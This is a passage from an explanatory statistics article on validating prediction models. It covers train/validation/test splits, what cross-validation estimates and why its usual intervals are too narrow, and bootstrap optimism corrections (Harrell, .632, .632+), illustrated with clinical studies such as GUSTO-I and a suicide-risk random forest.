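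Their results on real data look worse. They drew samples of 50 from radar measurements of cropland and fitted models to tell corn from oats. Intervals that should have missed the refitted model's true error rate 10% of the time missed it 35% of the time. The main cause is probably the small test sets rather than refitting. Each test set had ten cases, and with a true error rate of about 11%, roughly a third of such sets would contain no mistakes, which makes the model look too good. With samples of 100, the intervals missed 19% of the time.

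Refitting can also make a model worse, although this is unusual. For example, if a minimum-norm regression with 110 coefficients is fitted to pure noise, the earlier formula gives an expected error on new cases of 3.8σ² with 80 fitting cases and 12.1σ² with 100. The error rises because the refit moves the model closer to the double-descent peak. The score from the split is measured before the refit, so it would not reflect this increase.

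### Training, validation and test sets

If the analyst also has to choose between models or tune a penalty, two sets aren't enough. The usual solution is to split the data three ways:

- The training set is for fitting each candidate model.
- The validation set, or tuning set, is for comparing the candidates and choosing one.
- The test set is for scoring the chosen model once.

In an example from Runestone Academy, a team trains several decision trees and neural networks, picks the one with the lowest validation error, and reports its error on a separate test set. As with a tuned penalty, the chosen model's validation error is likely to be too low, but its test error is unbiased.

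Clinical researchers often use "validation" for the final test, which can be confusing. *Developing clinical prediction models* (Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues, 2024) describes "split sample internal validation" as fitting a model to one part of the data and assessing its performance on the other. A reader who sees a "validation AUC" should therefore check whether the researchers used the validation cases to choose the model.

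A three-way split leaves even less data for fitting. If 150 of 1,000 patients have the outcome, a 60/20/20 split leaves about 90 of those 150 for fitting, 30 for tuning and 30 for testing. The analyst can use the validation data for fitting too, by refitting the chosen procedure to the training and validation sets together before using the test set. The test score then applies to the refitted model, and its interval is valid as long as the analyst doesn't refit afterwards.

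## What does cross-validation estimate, and how precisely?

Cross-validation mainly estimates how well a fitting procedure performs on average when trained on slightly fewer cases than the full sample contains. It is more precise than a single split of the same data because it uses every case for testing. But the usual formula often gives a margin of error that is too small, especially when there are many inputs relative to the number of cases.

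K-fold cross-validation has four steps:

1. Divide the n cases at random into K equal parts, called folds.
2. Set one fold aside and run the whole fitting procedure on the other K − 1 folds.
3. Predict the cases in the fold set aside and record the loss on each.
4. Do the same for every other fold, then average the n losses.

With 100 cases and ten folds, K-fold cross-validation fits ten models to 90 cases each. The analyst normally discards these models and fits a final one to all 100 cases. Repeated K-fold cross-validation runs the procedure several times with new random folds and averages the results. In leave-one-out cross-validation, K equals the number of cases, n, so each fold is a single case.

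*Section 4.8*, an online textbook section on cross-validation, credits Allen with a leave-one-out statistic for regression in 1974 and Stone with the theoretical foundations of cross-validation in the same year. In 1975 Geisser called cross-validation a "predictive jackknife". The jackknife is an older technique that also leaves out cases, but it uses the recalculated statistics to estimate a variance.

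### Leave-one-out without refitting

Leave-one-out seems to require n fits, but for least squares one is enough. Suppose we remove case i, refit, and get the prediction ŷ₍₋ᵢ₎ for it. If we put the case back with its outcome changed to exactly ŷ₍₋ᵢ₎, the fit stays the same, because the new point already lies on it. The fit without case i is therefore the same as a fit to the full sample with yᵢ changed to ŷ₍₋ᵢ₎. Changing yᵢ by one unit changes its fitted value by hᵢᵢ, known as the leverage of the case, so

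ŷ₍₋ᵢ₎ = ŷᵢ − hᵢᵢ(yᵢ − ŷ₍₋ᵢ₎).

Rearranging gives

yᵢ − ŷ₍₋ᵢ₎ = (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)/(1 − hᵢᵢ).

The leave-one-out score is the average square of these adjusted residuals, a shortcut given in Stanford's *Leave one out cross-validation (LOOCV)*. With 50 coefficients and 100 cases, the average leverage is 0.5, so the adjustment roughly doubles each residual and quadruples its square. This raises the apparent error of 0.5σ² to about 2σ², close to the true error of 2.02σ².

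For logistic regression, similar shortcuts are only approximate. *Computational and technical notes on cross-validating regression models* (Fox and Monette, 2026) describes R software that uses efficient computations for linear and generalised linear models, because refitting the model for every case can be far too slow in a large data set.

### The bias from smaller training sets

As with a single split, each held-out prediction comes from a model fitted to fewer than n cases. The earlier least-squares formula gives an expected error of σ²(1 + p/(m − p − 1)) after fitting to m cases, so with n = 100 cross-validation aims at these values, in units of σ²:

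| Method | Training cases | 5 coefficients | 50 coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 80 | 1.07 | 2.72 |
| 10-fold | 90 | 1.06 | 2.28 |
| Leave-one-out | 99 | 1.05 | 2.04 |
| Final model | 100 | 1.05 | 2.02 |

The bias hardly matters for a model with five coefficients, but with 50, five-fold cross-validation overstates the final model's error by about a third. Two-fold cross-validation would fit the 50 coefficients to only 50 cases, which would make the expected error infinite.

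Park and Lee (2026), in *Single-fit inference for the realized prediction error of a logistic model*, prove a similar result for logistic regression with many Gaussian predictors. In large samples, ten-fold cross-validation of a model fitted to ten patients per predictor gives the performance of a model fitted to nine.

The bias normally makes a model look worse than it is, but near the double-descent peak it can make the model look better than it is, as in the earlier example of refitting a minimum-norm regression.

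### The procedure or the fitted model?

Even an unbiased cross-validation score may contain no information about whether this particular sample produced a good or a bad model. One example is a model that predicts every new case with ȳ, the average of ten normally distributed outcomes. Its error on new cases depends on how far ȳ is from the true mean μ. Adding 0.5 to all ten outcomes moves ȳ by 0.5, which changes that error. But the cross-validation score stays the same, because each held-out outcome and its prediction both move by 0.5. The score depends only on how the outcomes spread around ȳ, and for normal data that spread is independent of ȳ.

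Bates and colleagues prove that, for least squares in general, the cross-validation score is independent of the fitted model's true error given the inputs. They assume a correct linear model and normal noise of constant variance. Adding any linear function of the inputs to the outcomes doesn't change the score, so the score depends on the outcomes only through the residuals of the fit to all the data. The true error depends only on the estimated coefficients, which are independent of those residuals given the inputs.

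If someone collected fresh outcomes at the same inputs and cross-validated on those instead, the new score would therefore estimate the original model's error just as well as the score from the original data.

Cross-validation therefore estimates the performance of the fitting procedure better than that of the fitted model. When n and p grow in proportion, the correlation between the cross-validation score and the fitted model's error tends to zero. When p stays fixed and n grows, the difference between the procedure's error and the fitted model's error shrinks faster than the score's uncertainty, so the distinction stops mattering. The theorem also covers Mallows's Cp, the bootstrap, and a single split followed by a refit. It doesn't cover logistic regression or penalised models, for which Bates and colleagues found in simulations that the score followed the fitted model's error only weakly.

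Krupkin and Hardin (2023), in *Prediction Error Estimation in Random Forests*, report the opposite pattern for forests that classify cases into two groups. They simulated data with 10 or 100 uncorrelated predictors, most of them noise, and repeated each setting 1,000 times. For logistic regression, the four-fold cross-validation score was on average closer to the procedure's error, as Bates and colleagues had found, but for random forests it was closer to the fitted model's error. In 20 data sets of 50 cases each, forests with a high score also tended to have a high true error, while logistic regression showed no such relationship.

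These results don't contradict the theorem, which relies on a property of least squares that forests lack. Krupkin and Hardin suggest that averaging many resampled trees may explain the results, but they don't test this. The differences they measured were always below 0.01, so an analyst using a forest can probably treat the score as an estimate of either quantity.

### Why the usual intervals are too narrow

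The usual standard error is the standard deviation of the n held-out losses divided by √n, as for a test set of n cases. This would be right if the losses were independent, but they are not. In one simulation, Bates and colleagues fitted a lasso-penalised logistic regression to 90 cases with 1,000 inputs, four of which affected the outcome. Intervals based on the usual standard error should have missed the true error 10% of the time, but they missed it 31% of the time. They needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to achieve the intended 10%.

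The losses are correlated for two reasons. Cases in the same fold get their predictions from the same model, so a bad model raises all their losses together. Cases in different folds get theirs from models that share most of their training data, and each case helps to fit the model that predicts the other. Let a₁ be the variance of one loss, a₂ the covariance of two losses in the same fold, and a₃ the covariance of two losses in different folds. The variance of the average is then

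(1/n)[a₁ + (n/K − 1)a₂ + (n − n/K)a₃].

With 90 cases and ten folds, the bracket is a₁ + 8a₂ + 81a₃. Each covariance is tiny, but there are many of them. In that simulation the true variance was 2.65 times the usual estimate, and an average correlation of about 0.02 between losses is enough to produce such a gap.

Bates and colleagues widen the intervals by measuring how wrong cross-validation is on parts of the data:

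1. Set one fold aside and cross-validate on the remaining K − 1 folds to get an estimated error.
2. Fit the model to all of those K − 1 folds and score it on the fold set aside.
3. Square the difference between the estimate and the score.
4. Subtract the part of that square due to the small size of the fold, which is the variance of its losses divided by their number.

The first step did not use the fold set aside, so the noise in that fold's score is uncorrelated with the error of the cross-validation estimate. The remainder after the subtraction is on average the squared error of cross-validation. The scheme averages this remainder over all folds and many random partitions, and rescales it slightly because the K − 1 folds contain fewer than n cases. It also corrects for the training-size bias.

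The table shows how often nominal 90% intervals missed the fitted model's true error:

| Simulation | Usual intervals | Bates and colleagues' scheme | Relative width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 100 cases, 20 inputs | 18% | 8% | 1.23 |
| Lasso logistic regression, 200 cases, 1,000 inputs | 21% | 8% | 1.66 |
| Lasso regression, 50 cases, 500 inputs | 22% | 12% | 1.27 |
| Lasso regression, 100 cases, 500 inputs | 27% | 5% | 1.89 |

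The intervals cover the fitted model's error, even though the cross-validation score is barely correlated with it, because they are wide enough to account for sampling variation. The main drawback is the amount of computation. With ten folds and the 200 random partitions used in these simulations, the algorithm as written requires fitting the model 20,000 times.

Bates and colleagues call their scheme nested cross-validation. It corrects the width of the interval and isn't a method for tuning. The name more often means repeating all tuning inside each training part, which keeps the tuning from making the score too good but doesn't correct the interval's width.

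### No unbiased variance estimate from one run

In 2004, Bengio and Grandvalet proved that no estimator based on the losses from a single run gives an unbiased estimate of the variance for every population. The three covariances therefore can't all be estimated without bias from one run.

The difficulty is easiest to see for estimators built from products of losses. If the losses have mean μ, the expected product of two of them is their covariance plus μ². The weights on the three covariances in the variance formula above add up to 1, so combining the products with the same weights gives an expected value equal to the variance plus μ². Removing the μ² requires an unbiased estimate of it. An independent test set provides one, because the product of two different losses has an expected value of μ². In cross-validation, the expected value of every such product also includes an unknown covariance.

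The result still allows useful estimates, but they must involve further fits (as in Bates and colleagues' scheme), assumptions about the procedure, or some bias.

### The two roles of each case

*A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) derives an exact formula for the variance of the cross-validation score at any sample size. Each case affects the score in two ways. When it is held out, its own loss enters the average, and some cases are harder to predict than others. When it is used for training, it changes the models that predict the other cases.

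Let vᵢ be case i's share of all the held-out predictions, and wᵢ its share of all the training use. Each set of shares adds up to 1. The main part of the variance is

V Σvᵢ² + T Σwᵢ² + 2C Σvᵢwᵢ,

where V is the variance of a case's effect through its own loss, T is the variance of its effect through training, and C is the covariance between the two effects. The full formula adds terms for the joint effects of two or more cases. The constants V, T and C depend on the population, the model, the loss and the training size, while the shares depend only on how the analyst splits the data.

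In K-fold cross-validation, each case is held out once and used for training K − 1 times, so every share is 1/n and the main part is (V + T + 2C)/n. The usual standard error includes only V. In O'Connell and Speiser's simulation with the Brier score, T + 2C made up 45% of the main part.

However, T and C vanish in large samples if the analyst scores a model with the same smooth loss that the fit minimised, because a small change in the coefficients near the minimum barely affects that loss. This applies to the log loss of a logistic regression, but generally not to its Brier score. The sample may need to be quite large. In Bates and colleagues' least-squares simulation with 20 inputs, where the loss also matched the fit, the usual intervals had poor coverage until there were about 400 cases.

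The formula also shows why K-fold cross-validation gives a more precise estimate than repeated random splits. Ten independent 90/10 splits take as many fits as ten-fold cross-validation, but on average about 35% of the cases never appear in a test part, while some others appear several times. Uneven shares have a larger sum of squares, which here adds 0.9V/n to the variance, nearly doubling it if T and C are negligible. The extra variance falls in proportion to the number of splits, so reducing it to 0.1V/n takes 90 splits.

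### Is leave-one-out too variable?

O'Connell and Speiser show that a common argument against leave-one-out, that its almost identical training sets make the score highly variable, is misleading. Overlap does make the losses covary, but in the main part of the variance these covariances add up to (T + 2C)/n for every number of folds. With fewer folds, the training sets overlap less, but more cases share a model.

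The total variance of a cross-validation estimate is the sum of sampling variance, which comes from the random draw of the data, and split noise, which comes from the random assignment to folds. Sampling variance depends on the training size but not on how the analyst forms the folds. Leave-one-out has no split noise because there is only one way to form its folds. If sampling variance doesn't rise with the training size, no other K-fold design can have a smaller total variance than leave-one-out.

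For the plain average of 100 normal outcomes, we can calculate everything exactly. The figures are in units of σ², and the true expected error is 1.0100:

| Folds | Expected score | Standard deviation of the score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0200 | 0.1510 |
| 5 | 1.0125 | 0.1448 |
| 10 | 1.0111 | 0.1440 |
| 100 (leave-one-out) | 1.0101 | 0.1436 |

Leave-one-out is best on both measures, but its standard deviation is less than 1% below that of five-fold cross-validation. In an example like this, the number of folds makes little difference to precision, so there is no strong reason to prefer leave-one-out if it takes much longer to compute.

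O'Connell and Speiser checked their formula against simulations with 250 to 1,000 cases. The measured variances were 0.99 to 1.06 times the predicted ones. With 250 cases, the variance of squared error and of the Brier score fell steadily as the number of folds increased from two to leave-one-out. They used only one kind of model, a smoother that averages nearby outcomes. They also give examples, which they consider unusual, where sampling variance rises with training size. This presumably happens near the double-descent peak, where a few more training cases make the predictions much less stable. The old advice may therefore be right for some procedures, but not because of overlap alone.

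The AUC is a clearer exception, because it compares pairs of cases. Ordinary K-fold compares only pairs in the same fold, so ten-fold uses about a tenth of the available pairs, and leave-one-out has none to compare. In the simulations, five-fold gave a less variable AUC than ten-fold at every sample size. One remedy is leave-pair-out, which holds out each possible pair of one case with the outcome and one without, in turn. A version that needs less computation divides each of these two groups into K folds and fits a model for each of the K² combinations of one fold from each group.

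Repeating K-fold with new partitions reduces only the split noise, so the spread of the repeated scores is a poor margin of error. For the average of 100 outcomes, ten-fold scores from different partitions of the same data would typically vary by about 0.01σ², while the score's true standard deviation is 0.14σ². An interval based on the first figure would be about 15 times too narrow.

### Estimators for the fitted model

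Some recent methods aim directly at fitted-model performance. Pan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance*, start with a model fitted to one part of the data and its score on the rest. They then make about 40 other random splits and average all the scores, which gives a steadier estimate of how such models perform in general. The simpler of their two estimators is a weighted average:

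(s/σ₀² + m/τ²)/(1/σ₀² + 1/τ²),

where s is the model's own held-out score, σ₀² is its estimated variance, m is the average over all splits, and τ² is the estimated variance in true performance between models. Suppose the model's own error rate is 0.20 with a standard error of 0.04, the average is 0.25, and true error rates vary between models with a standard deviation of 0.02. The estimate is then 0.24, close to the average, because the model's own score is the noisier guide.

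In simulations with 150 cases and 50 inputs, this estimator and a fully Bayesian version did about as well as or better than both the single score and the average, whatever the size of the split. The Bayesian 95% intervals were less reliable, containing the true value 89% to 95% of the time for squared error and 85% to 93% for the AUC.

The gains on real data were modest. Pan and colleagues took 300 hourly records of bicycle rentals, fitted random forests to 80 of them and tested the forests on the other 220. The true mean squared error was 17,665. The single score and the average were off by an average of about 2,050 and 2,040, and the new estimates by 1,925 and 1,940. The new estimates also apply to the model fitted to the 80 records, not to one refitted to all 300.

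Park and Lee avoid both splitting and refitting for logistic regression. Fitting pulls each patient's log-odds towards that patient's own outcome, so their method pushes the log-odds back by λ(π̂ᵢ − yᵢ), where π̂ᵢ is the fitted probability. The same λ applies to every patient and solves

(1/n) Σ λdᵢ/(1 + λdᵢ) = p/n, with dᵢ = π̂ᵢ(1 − π̂ᵢ).

The idea is close to the leave-one-out shortcut. In least squares every dᵢ would be 1, so λ = p/(n − p), which is the shortcut's correction with each leverage replaced by the average, p/n.

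Across ten simulated settings with Gaussian predictors, the method's average error in estimating AUC ranged from −0.004 to 0.002, compared with −0.011 to 0.000 for ten-fold cross-validation. Its 95% intervals for the Brier score and log loss contained the fitted model's true value in 93.0% to 96.6% of samples. Treating the adjusted losses as independent lowered this coverage to 75% in the worst setting, because they all depend on the same fit and λ.

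The method is less reliable when the predictors are far from Gaussian and the sample is small. Park and Lee took real predictor values from a study of hospital patients and simulated the outcomes. With 170 patients and 34 predictors, the 95% intervals for log loss covered the true value only 77% of the time, and in 4% of samples the logistic regression had no finite solution.

They therefore also offer a version for ridge-penalised models, based on approximate leave-one-out predictions. In repeated samples from the hospital data and a diabetes data set, its coverage was between 94.8% and 96.1%. The usual ten-fold intervals also did fairly well on the diabetes data, with 93.0% coverage for 100 patients and 93.8% for 200. That model had only six predictors, a fixed penalty and a score that nearly matched the loss it minimised, so the usual standard error left out little of the variation.

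## How does the bootstrap correct for optimism, and when does it fail?

Bootstrap correction estimates optimism by refitting the model to resampled versions of the data and measuring how much better each refitted model does on its own sample than on the original data. This works well when no single case has much influence on the fit. The correction removes too little optimism when a model follows individual outcomes closely, as nearest-neighbour rules do, random forests sometimes do, and ordinary logistic regression does if there are too many predictors for the data.

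### Harrell's correction

Clinical researchers mostly use a version by the biostatistician Frank Harrell, based on an estimate of optimism that Efron studied in 1983. It has six steps:

1. Fit the model to all n cases and record its apparent performance.
2. Draw a bootstrap sample of n cases, with replacement, from the data.
3. Run the whole fitting procedure again on the bootstrap sample, including any variable selection and tuning.
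4. Score the refitted model on the bootstrap sample and on the original data, and take the difference.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a few hundred times or more and average the differences.
6. Subtract the average from the apparent performance.

Suppose a model has an apparent AUC of 0.83. If the refitted models average 0.84 on their own samples and 0.82 on the original data, the estimated optimism is 0.02 and the corrected AUC is 0.83 − 0.02 = 0.81. For an error measure, where lower is better, the optimism is negative, so subtracting it makes the corrected error higher than the apparent error.

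The original data stand in for the population, and each bootstrap sample stands in for the original data. Every model is fitted to n cases, although some cases in each bootstrap sample are copies. The analyst keeps the model from step 1.

We can work out the result exactly for the plain average. Let s² be the apparent error. On average, a refit has an error of s²(1 − 1/n) on its own sample and s²(1 + 1/n) on the original data, so the estimated optimism is 2s²/n. With ten cases, s² averages 0.9σ², so the estimated optimism averages 0.18σ² and the corrected error averages 1.08σ². The true values are 0.20σ² and 1.10σ², so the correction removes nine tenths of the optimism.

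The bootstrap did less well in some of Efron's simulations. In the example from the first section, with 14 cases and two inputs, the true optimism was 0.096 and the bootstrap estimated it at 0.080 on average. With five inputs, the true optimism was 0.184 and the bootstrap's average estimate was only 0.103. Leave-one-out cross-validation was much closer on average, at 0.170, but its estimates varied about three times as much between samples, and the two methods had almost the same mean squared error.

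### Why the correction can be too small

When a refitted model is scored on the original data, it has already been fitted to about 63.2% of the cases. This overlap is harmless for some models but badly distorts the correction for others, depending on how the loss on a case changes with the number of copies of it in the bootstrap sample.

Let Nᵢ be the number of copies of case i in a bootstrap sample, and Qᵢ the refitted model's loss on that case. The average loss is (1/n) Σ NᵢQᵢ on the bootstrap sample and (1/n) Σ Qᵢ on the original data. Since Nᵢ averages 1, the estimated optimism is

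−(1/n) Σ Cov(Nᵢ, Qᵢ).

The quantity to estimate is roughly how much the loss on a case rises when the case is absent instead of present once. If every copy lowers the loss by the same amount b, the covariance is close to −b, because Nᵢ has a variance close to 1, and the estimate is right. But if the first copy lowers the loss a lot and further copies barely lower it, the average drop per copy is smaller than the drop from zero copies to one, so the estimate is too small. Efron found this pattern in all five of his experiments and expected it to be strong in highly overfitted models.

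A nearest-neighbour classifier trained on random labels is close to the worst case for optimism. Each case has a label of 0 or 1 chosen by coin flip, and the classifier gives any new case the label of the closest case in its sample. Its true error rate is 0.5, but its apparent error rate is 0 because each case in the sample is its own nearest neighbour.

A refitted classifier also makes no mistakes on its own bootstrap sample. On the original data, it correctly classifies the 63.2% of cases that are in its sample and misclassifies half of the remaining 36.8%, for an error rate of 0.184. The estimated optimism is therefore 0.184, while the true optimism is 0.5. Harrell's correction would give an estimated accuracy of 82% for a classifier that is no better than a coin flip, and drawing more bootstrap samples wouldn't help.

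### The .632 and .632+ estimators

An obvious remedy is to score each refitted model only on the cases left out of its bootstrap sample. This left-out error avoids overlap between the cases used for fitting and testing, but it is usually too high because each model is fitted to fewer distinct cases than the full sample contains. Efron and Tibshirani (1997) say in *Improvements on Cross-Validation* that it closely agrees with the error from repeatedly fitting to half the data and testing on the other half.

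The .632 estimator, which Efron proposed in 1983, averages the left-out error with the apparent error:

.632 estimate = 0.368 × apparent error + 0.632 × left-out error.

The weights come from an argument about distance. The apparent error is the error at zero distance from the sample, because it uses the sample's own cases. A new case lies at some typical distance d from its nearest neighbour in the sample. With only 0.632n distinct cases to be near, a left-out case lies about d/0.632 away. If the error rises in a straight line with distance, from a at zero with slope b, then

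- the apparent error is a,
- the error on new cases is a + bd,
- the left-out error is a + bd/0.632.

Moving 63.2% of the way from the apparent error to the left-out error gives a + bd, which is the formula above. Efron admitted that this motivation was weak and that the estimator's success in his simulations might be a fluke.

The straight line describes the nearest-neighbour classifier poorly. On random labels, the classifier's error is 0 at zero distance and 0.5 at any other distance, so the .632 estimate is 0.632 × 0.5 ≈ 0.32, below the true error of 0.5.

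Efron and Tibshirani designed the .632+ estimator for such cases. It puts more weight on the left-out error when overfitting is severe. To judge severity, they use the no-information error γ, the error the model would have if the inputs and outcomes were unrelated. For a yes-or-no outcome, γ = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, where p is the share of cases with a yes and q the share for which the model predicts one. Then

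R = (left-out error − apparent error)/(γ − apparent error),

w = 0.632/(1 − 0.368R),

.632+ estimate = (1 − w) × apparent error + w × left-out error.

R is 0 when there is no sign of overfitting, which gives the ordinary .632 weights. R is 1 when the left-out error equals the no-information error rate γ, and then w is 1 and the apparent error gets no weight. For example, if the apparent error is 0.10, the left-out error is 0.30 and γ is 0.50, then R is 0.5 and w is 0.77. The .632+ estimate is then 0.25, compared with 0.23 for .632.

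The formula for w comes from the same distance argument, but with a curve that levels off at γ instead of the straight line. Efron and Tibshirani called this a reasonable plausibility argument and not much more.

For random labels, R = 1 and the .632+ estimate is 0.5, which is correct. The table compares these calculations with a simulation by Efron and Tibshirani that used 20 cases and two inputs. The last column is the root mean squared error, the typical size of the mistake in a single sample.

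| Estimate | Calculated | Simulated average | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent error | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Bootstrap optimism correction | 0.18 | 0.180 | 0.322 |
| .632 | 0.32 | 0.320 | 0.190 |
| .632+ | 0.50 | 0.439 | 0.092 |
| Left-out error | 0.50 | 0.507 | 0.097 |
| Leave-one-out cross-validation | 0.50 | 0.513 | 0.136 |

The simulated average for .632+ is below 0.5 because the method caps the left-out error at γ. In small samples the estimate of γ is a little low (it averages 0.475 with 20 random labels), and the cap lowers only the high estimates. Capping pushes the average further below 0.5 but still improves the individual estimates, since none should be much above 0.5 here.

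### Is the bootstrap more precise than cross-validation?

Efron and Tibshirani ran 24 such experiments, some on simulated data and some on real data, with training sets of 14 to 100 cases. The classifiers included linear discriminants, nearest neighbours and decision trees. In most of the experiments, .632+ had a smaller typical error than leave-one-out cross-validation, and the median ratio of the first error to the second was 0.78.

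Most of the bootstrap's gain over leave-one-out cross-validation comes from averaging. When the loss is simply right or wrong, a small change in the data can flip a prediction, so it helps that the bootstrap scores each case with many models instead of one. The standard deviation of its left-out error was 0.79 times that of leave-one-out, about the improvement expected from 60% more data.

These results somewhat overstate the bootstrap's advantage. In seven of the experiments the outcomes were unrelated to the inputs, and the cap at γ helps most in that case. Cross-validation can also be repeated to average over more models. In the random-label example, ten repeats of five-fold cross-validation used 50 fits, as the bootstrap did, and reduced the typical mistake from 0.136 to 0.117. Efron and Tibshirani also expected little difference for smoother losses such as squared error.

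### Heart attack patients and events per variable

Optimism is much easier to correct in logistic regression with a moderate number of predictors than in a nearest-neighbour rule. *Re-evaluation of the comparative effectiveness of bootstrap-based optimism correction methods* (Iba, Shinozaki and colleagues, 2021) used data on 2,188 heart attack patients from the western region of the GUSTO-I trial, about 6% of whom died within 30 days. The table shows the AUC of two unpenalised models for predicting these deaths.

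| Predictors | Apparent | Harrell | .632 | .632+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.811 | 0.810 |
| 17 | 0.832 | 0.811 | 0.811 | 0.810 |

The nine extra predictors raised the apparent AUC by 0.013, but almost none of that improvement remained after correction. All three methods gave similar results, so the choice between them didn't matter here.

To find out when it does matter, Iba and colleagues simulated patients like these in 80 settings, with 2,000 data sets in each, and measured the true AUC on 500,000 new cases. They expressed sample size as events per variable, the number of patients with the outcome divided by the number of candidate predictors. With at least ten events per variable, all three corrections generally worked well.

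With three events per variable, the three bootstrap corrections gave different results. When half the patients had the outcome, the apparent AUC of an unpenalised eight-predictor model was 0.14 too high. Harrell's correction and .632 left it 0.03 to 0.04 too high, while .632+ made it about 0.01 too low. When only one patient in 16 had the outcome, Harrell's correction and .632 were off by 0.01 or less, while .632+ was 0.02 too low.

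Both cases had three events per variable but different numbers of patients, which a rule of thumb based only on events per variable doesn't account for. With eight predictors, three events per variable means 24 patients with the outcome. That is a sample of 48 if half the patients have the outcome and 384 if one in 16 does.

Although .632+ was less biased, its typical error was about the same as that of the other methods, and it was larger for ridge, lasso and similar models in the smallest samples (0.07 to 0.10, compared with 0.05 to 0.08). Iba and colleagues attribute the larger error to unstable tuning of the penalty, which makes the estimated amount of overfitting, and therefore the weight w, fluctuate.

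### Logistic regression with many predictors

More data don't always remove the bias. Park and Lee consider unpenalised logistic regression with normally distributed predictors whose number grows in proportion to the number of patients. They prove that the error of Harrell's correction then settles at a generally nonzero value, however many bootstrap samples the analyst draws. The .632 estimator has the same problem.

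The bootstrap's estimate of optimism can be wrong for two reasons. First, a bootstrap sample has fewer distinct patients than the original data. With 100 predictors and 1,000 patients, the number of distinct patients per predictor falls from ten to about 6.3, so the refitted models overfit more than the original. Second, each bootstrap sample overlaps with the original data, so the refitted models look too good when tested on that data. The first effect raises the estimate and the second lowers it, but they may not cancel. When the predictors carry almost no information and there are many patients per predictor, about 29% of the optimism in the AUC remains after the correction.

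In their simulations with 1,000 patients, 100 predictors and a weak signal, the true AUC was 0.534 and Harrell's estimate averaged 0.046 too high. Doubling the number of patients and predictors left the error at 0.046. With a stronger signal, the true AUC was 0.691 and the error was 0.019. Ten-fold cross-validation underestimated the AUC by 0.005 or less in all three settings.

The calibration slope is an even clearer example. If the outcomes are pure noise, the slope on new patients should be 0, but Harrell's correction gives about 0.5, even with many patients per predictor. The earlier formula for linear regression, slope = V/(V + pσ²/n), suggests why. The noise that the original fit absorbed is present in the original data, so it acts as real signal when the model is refitted to resampled data. This false signal has a variance V of about pσ²/n, and resampling adds the same amount of new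 noise, so the slope is about a half.

Park and Lee also took random samples from a study of hospital patients, about a quarter of whom died. They fitted models of death in hospital using 34 predictors, then compared each estimated AUC with the AUC on the remaining patients. The last two columns give the average error of each estimate.

| Patients | Deaths per predictor | Harrell | Approximate leave-one-out |
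|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 | 13 | +0.001 | −0.002 |
| 680 | 5 | +0.007 | −0.002 |
| 340 | 2.6 | +0.017 | −0.009 |
| 170 | 1.3 | +0.076 | −0.006 |

This fits the simulations by Iba and colleagues, in which Harrell's correction was excellent with 13 deaths per predictor and poor with one or two. In the smallest samples, 49% of the bootstrap refits failed, and the correction could use only the others. Researchers might trust a model with 34 predictors and 170 patients because its AUC had been corrected, though few would trust it otherwise.

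### A random forest for suicide risk

A large sample doesn't guarantee a good correction either. In *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data*, Coley, Liao and colleagues (2023) predicted suicide within 90 days of an outpatient mental health visit. They had records of 9,610,318 visits to seven American health systems between 2009 and September 2014, with more than a hundred predictors such as diagnoses, prescriptions and earlier suicide attempts. A suicide followed 2,318 of the visits, or 24 in every 100,000.

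They fitted one random forest to all the visits and another to the visits of a random half of the patients. For the first forest, they estimated the AUC by five-fold cross-validation and by Harrell's correction with 500 bootstrap samples, each drawn by patient so that a person's visits stayed together. For the second, they used the other half of the patients as a test set. They also tested both forests on 3,754,137 visits from 2015 to September 2017.

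| Forest | Method | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All visits | Bootstrap correction | 0.878 | 0.861–0.890 |
| All visits | Cross-validation | 0.832 | 0.812–0.851 |
| All visits | Later visits | 0.811 | 0.768–0.849 |
| Half the patients | Test set | 0.846 | 0.817–0.870 |
| Half the patients | Later visits | 0.814 | 0.771–0.851 |

The bootstrap estimate was 0.067 higher than the AUC on later visits. Some of that gap could come from changes over time rather than from the method. For instance, the later patients were more often on Medicaid, and more of them had filled in a depression questionnaire in the previous year (43% compared with 13.5%).

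Cross-validation helps separate the two explanations because it estimated the performance of the same forest in the same earlier period. The difference between the bootstrap and cross-validation estimates, 0.046, is about two thirds of the gap and can't come from the later period. The other 0.021 may be due to changes over time, but it could also be chance, as only 710 of the later visits preceded a suicide and the intervals overlap widely.

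The sensitivity results are even stronger evidence that the overestimate came from the bootstrap method. The bootstrap estimated that flagging the riskiest tenth of visits would catch 63.2% of those followed by a suicide. Cross-validation estimated 50.5%, and the forest caught 53.0% in the later period. Sensitivity did not decline over time, so a decline cannot explain the bootstrap's higher estimate.

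It is unclear how far memorisation explains the failure. Coley and colleagues suspect the 63.2% overlap, but they didn't design their study to separate it from other possible causes, such as the rarity of the outcome. The forest can't have memorised single visits as a nearest-neighbour rule does, because every setting they tried for the full data required at least 50,000 visits in each leaf, the final group in which a tree places a case.

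But at the average rate, a leaf with 50,000 visits would contain only about 12 that preceded a suicide, and several of those could belong to one person. A tree that searches more than a hundred predictors for the best splits can easily isolate a few such people by luck. The most likely explanation therefore seems to be that the model partly memorised the rare outcomes, though nobody has tested this on these data. If so, the number of visits before a suicide (2,318) is a better guide to the risk of overfitting than the total number of visits (9.6 million).

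The error could have led to a wrong decision. The internal estimates made the forest fitted to all visits (0.878) look clearly better than the one fitted to half the patients (0.846), but the two were equally good on later visits.

Coley and colleagues suggest that bootstrap correction is adequate for simple models such as logistic regression but not for methods that become more complex as the data grow. Park and Lee's results show that it can fail for logistic regression too. Its accuracy seems to depend on how strongly the fit follows individual outcomes, which can be a problem for either kind of model. Coley and colleagues expected .632 and .632+ to overestimate performance here as well, because both include the apparent performance, but they didn't try them. If the left-out AUC were close to the cross-validated one, at about 0.83, it would be far from the no-information value of 0.5,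 so .632+ would still give the apparent AUC some weight.

### Confidence intervals after the correction

A corrected estimate also needs a confidence interval. Noma, Shinozaki and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence intervals of prediction accuracy measures for multivariable prediction models*, observed that many medical papers correct the AUC for optimism but report an uncorrected interval next to it. For the 17-predictor GUSTO-I model, the standard uncorrected interval, 0.796 to 0.867, is centred on the apparent AUC of 0.832 rather than the corrected value of 0.811.

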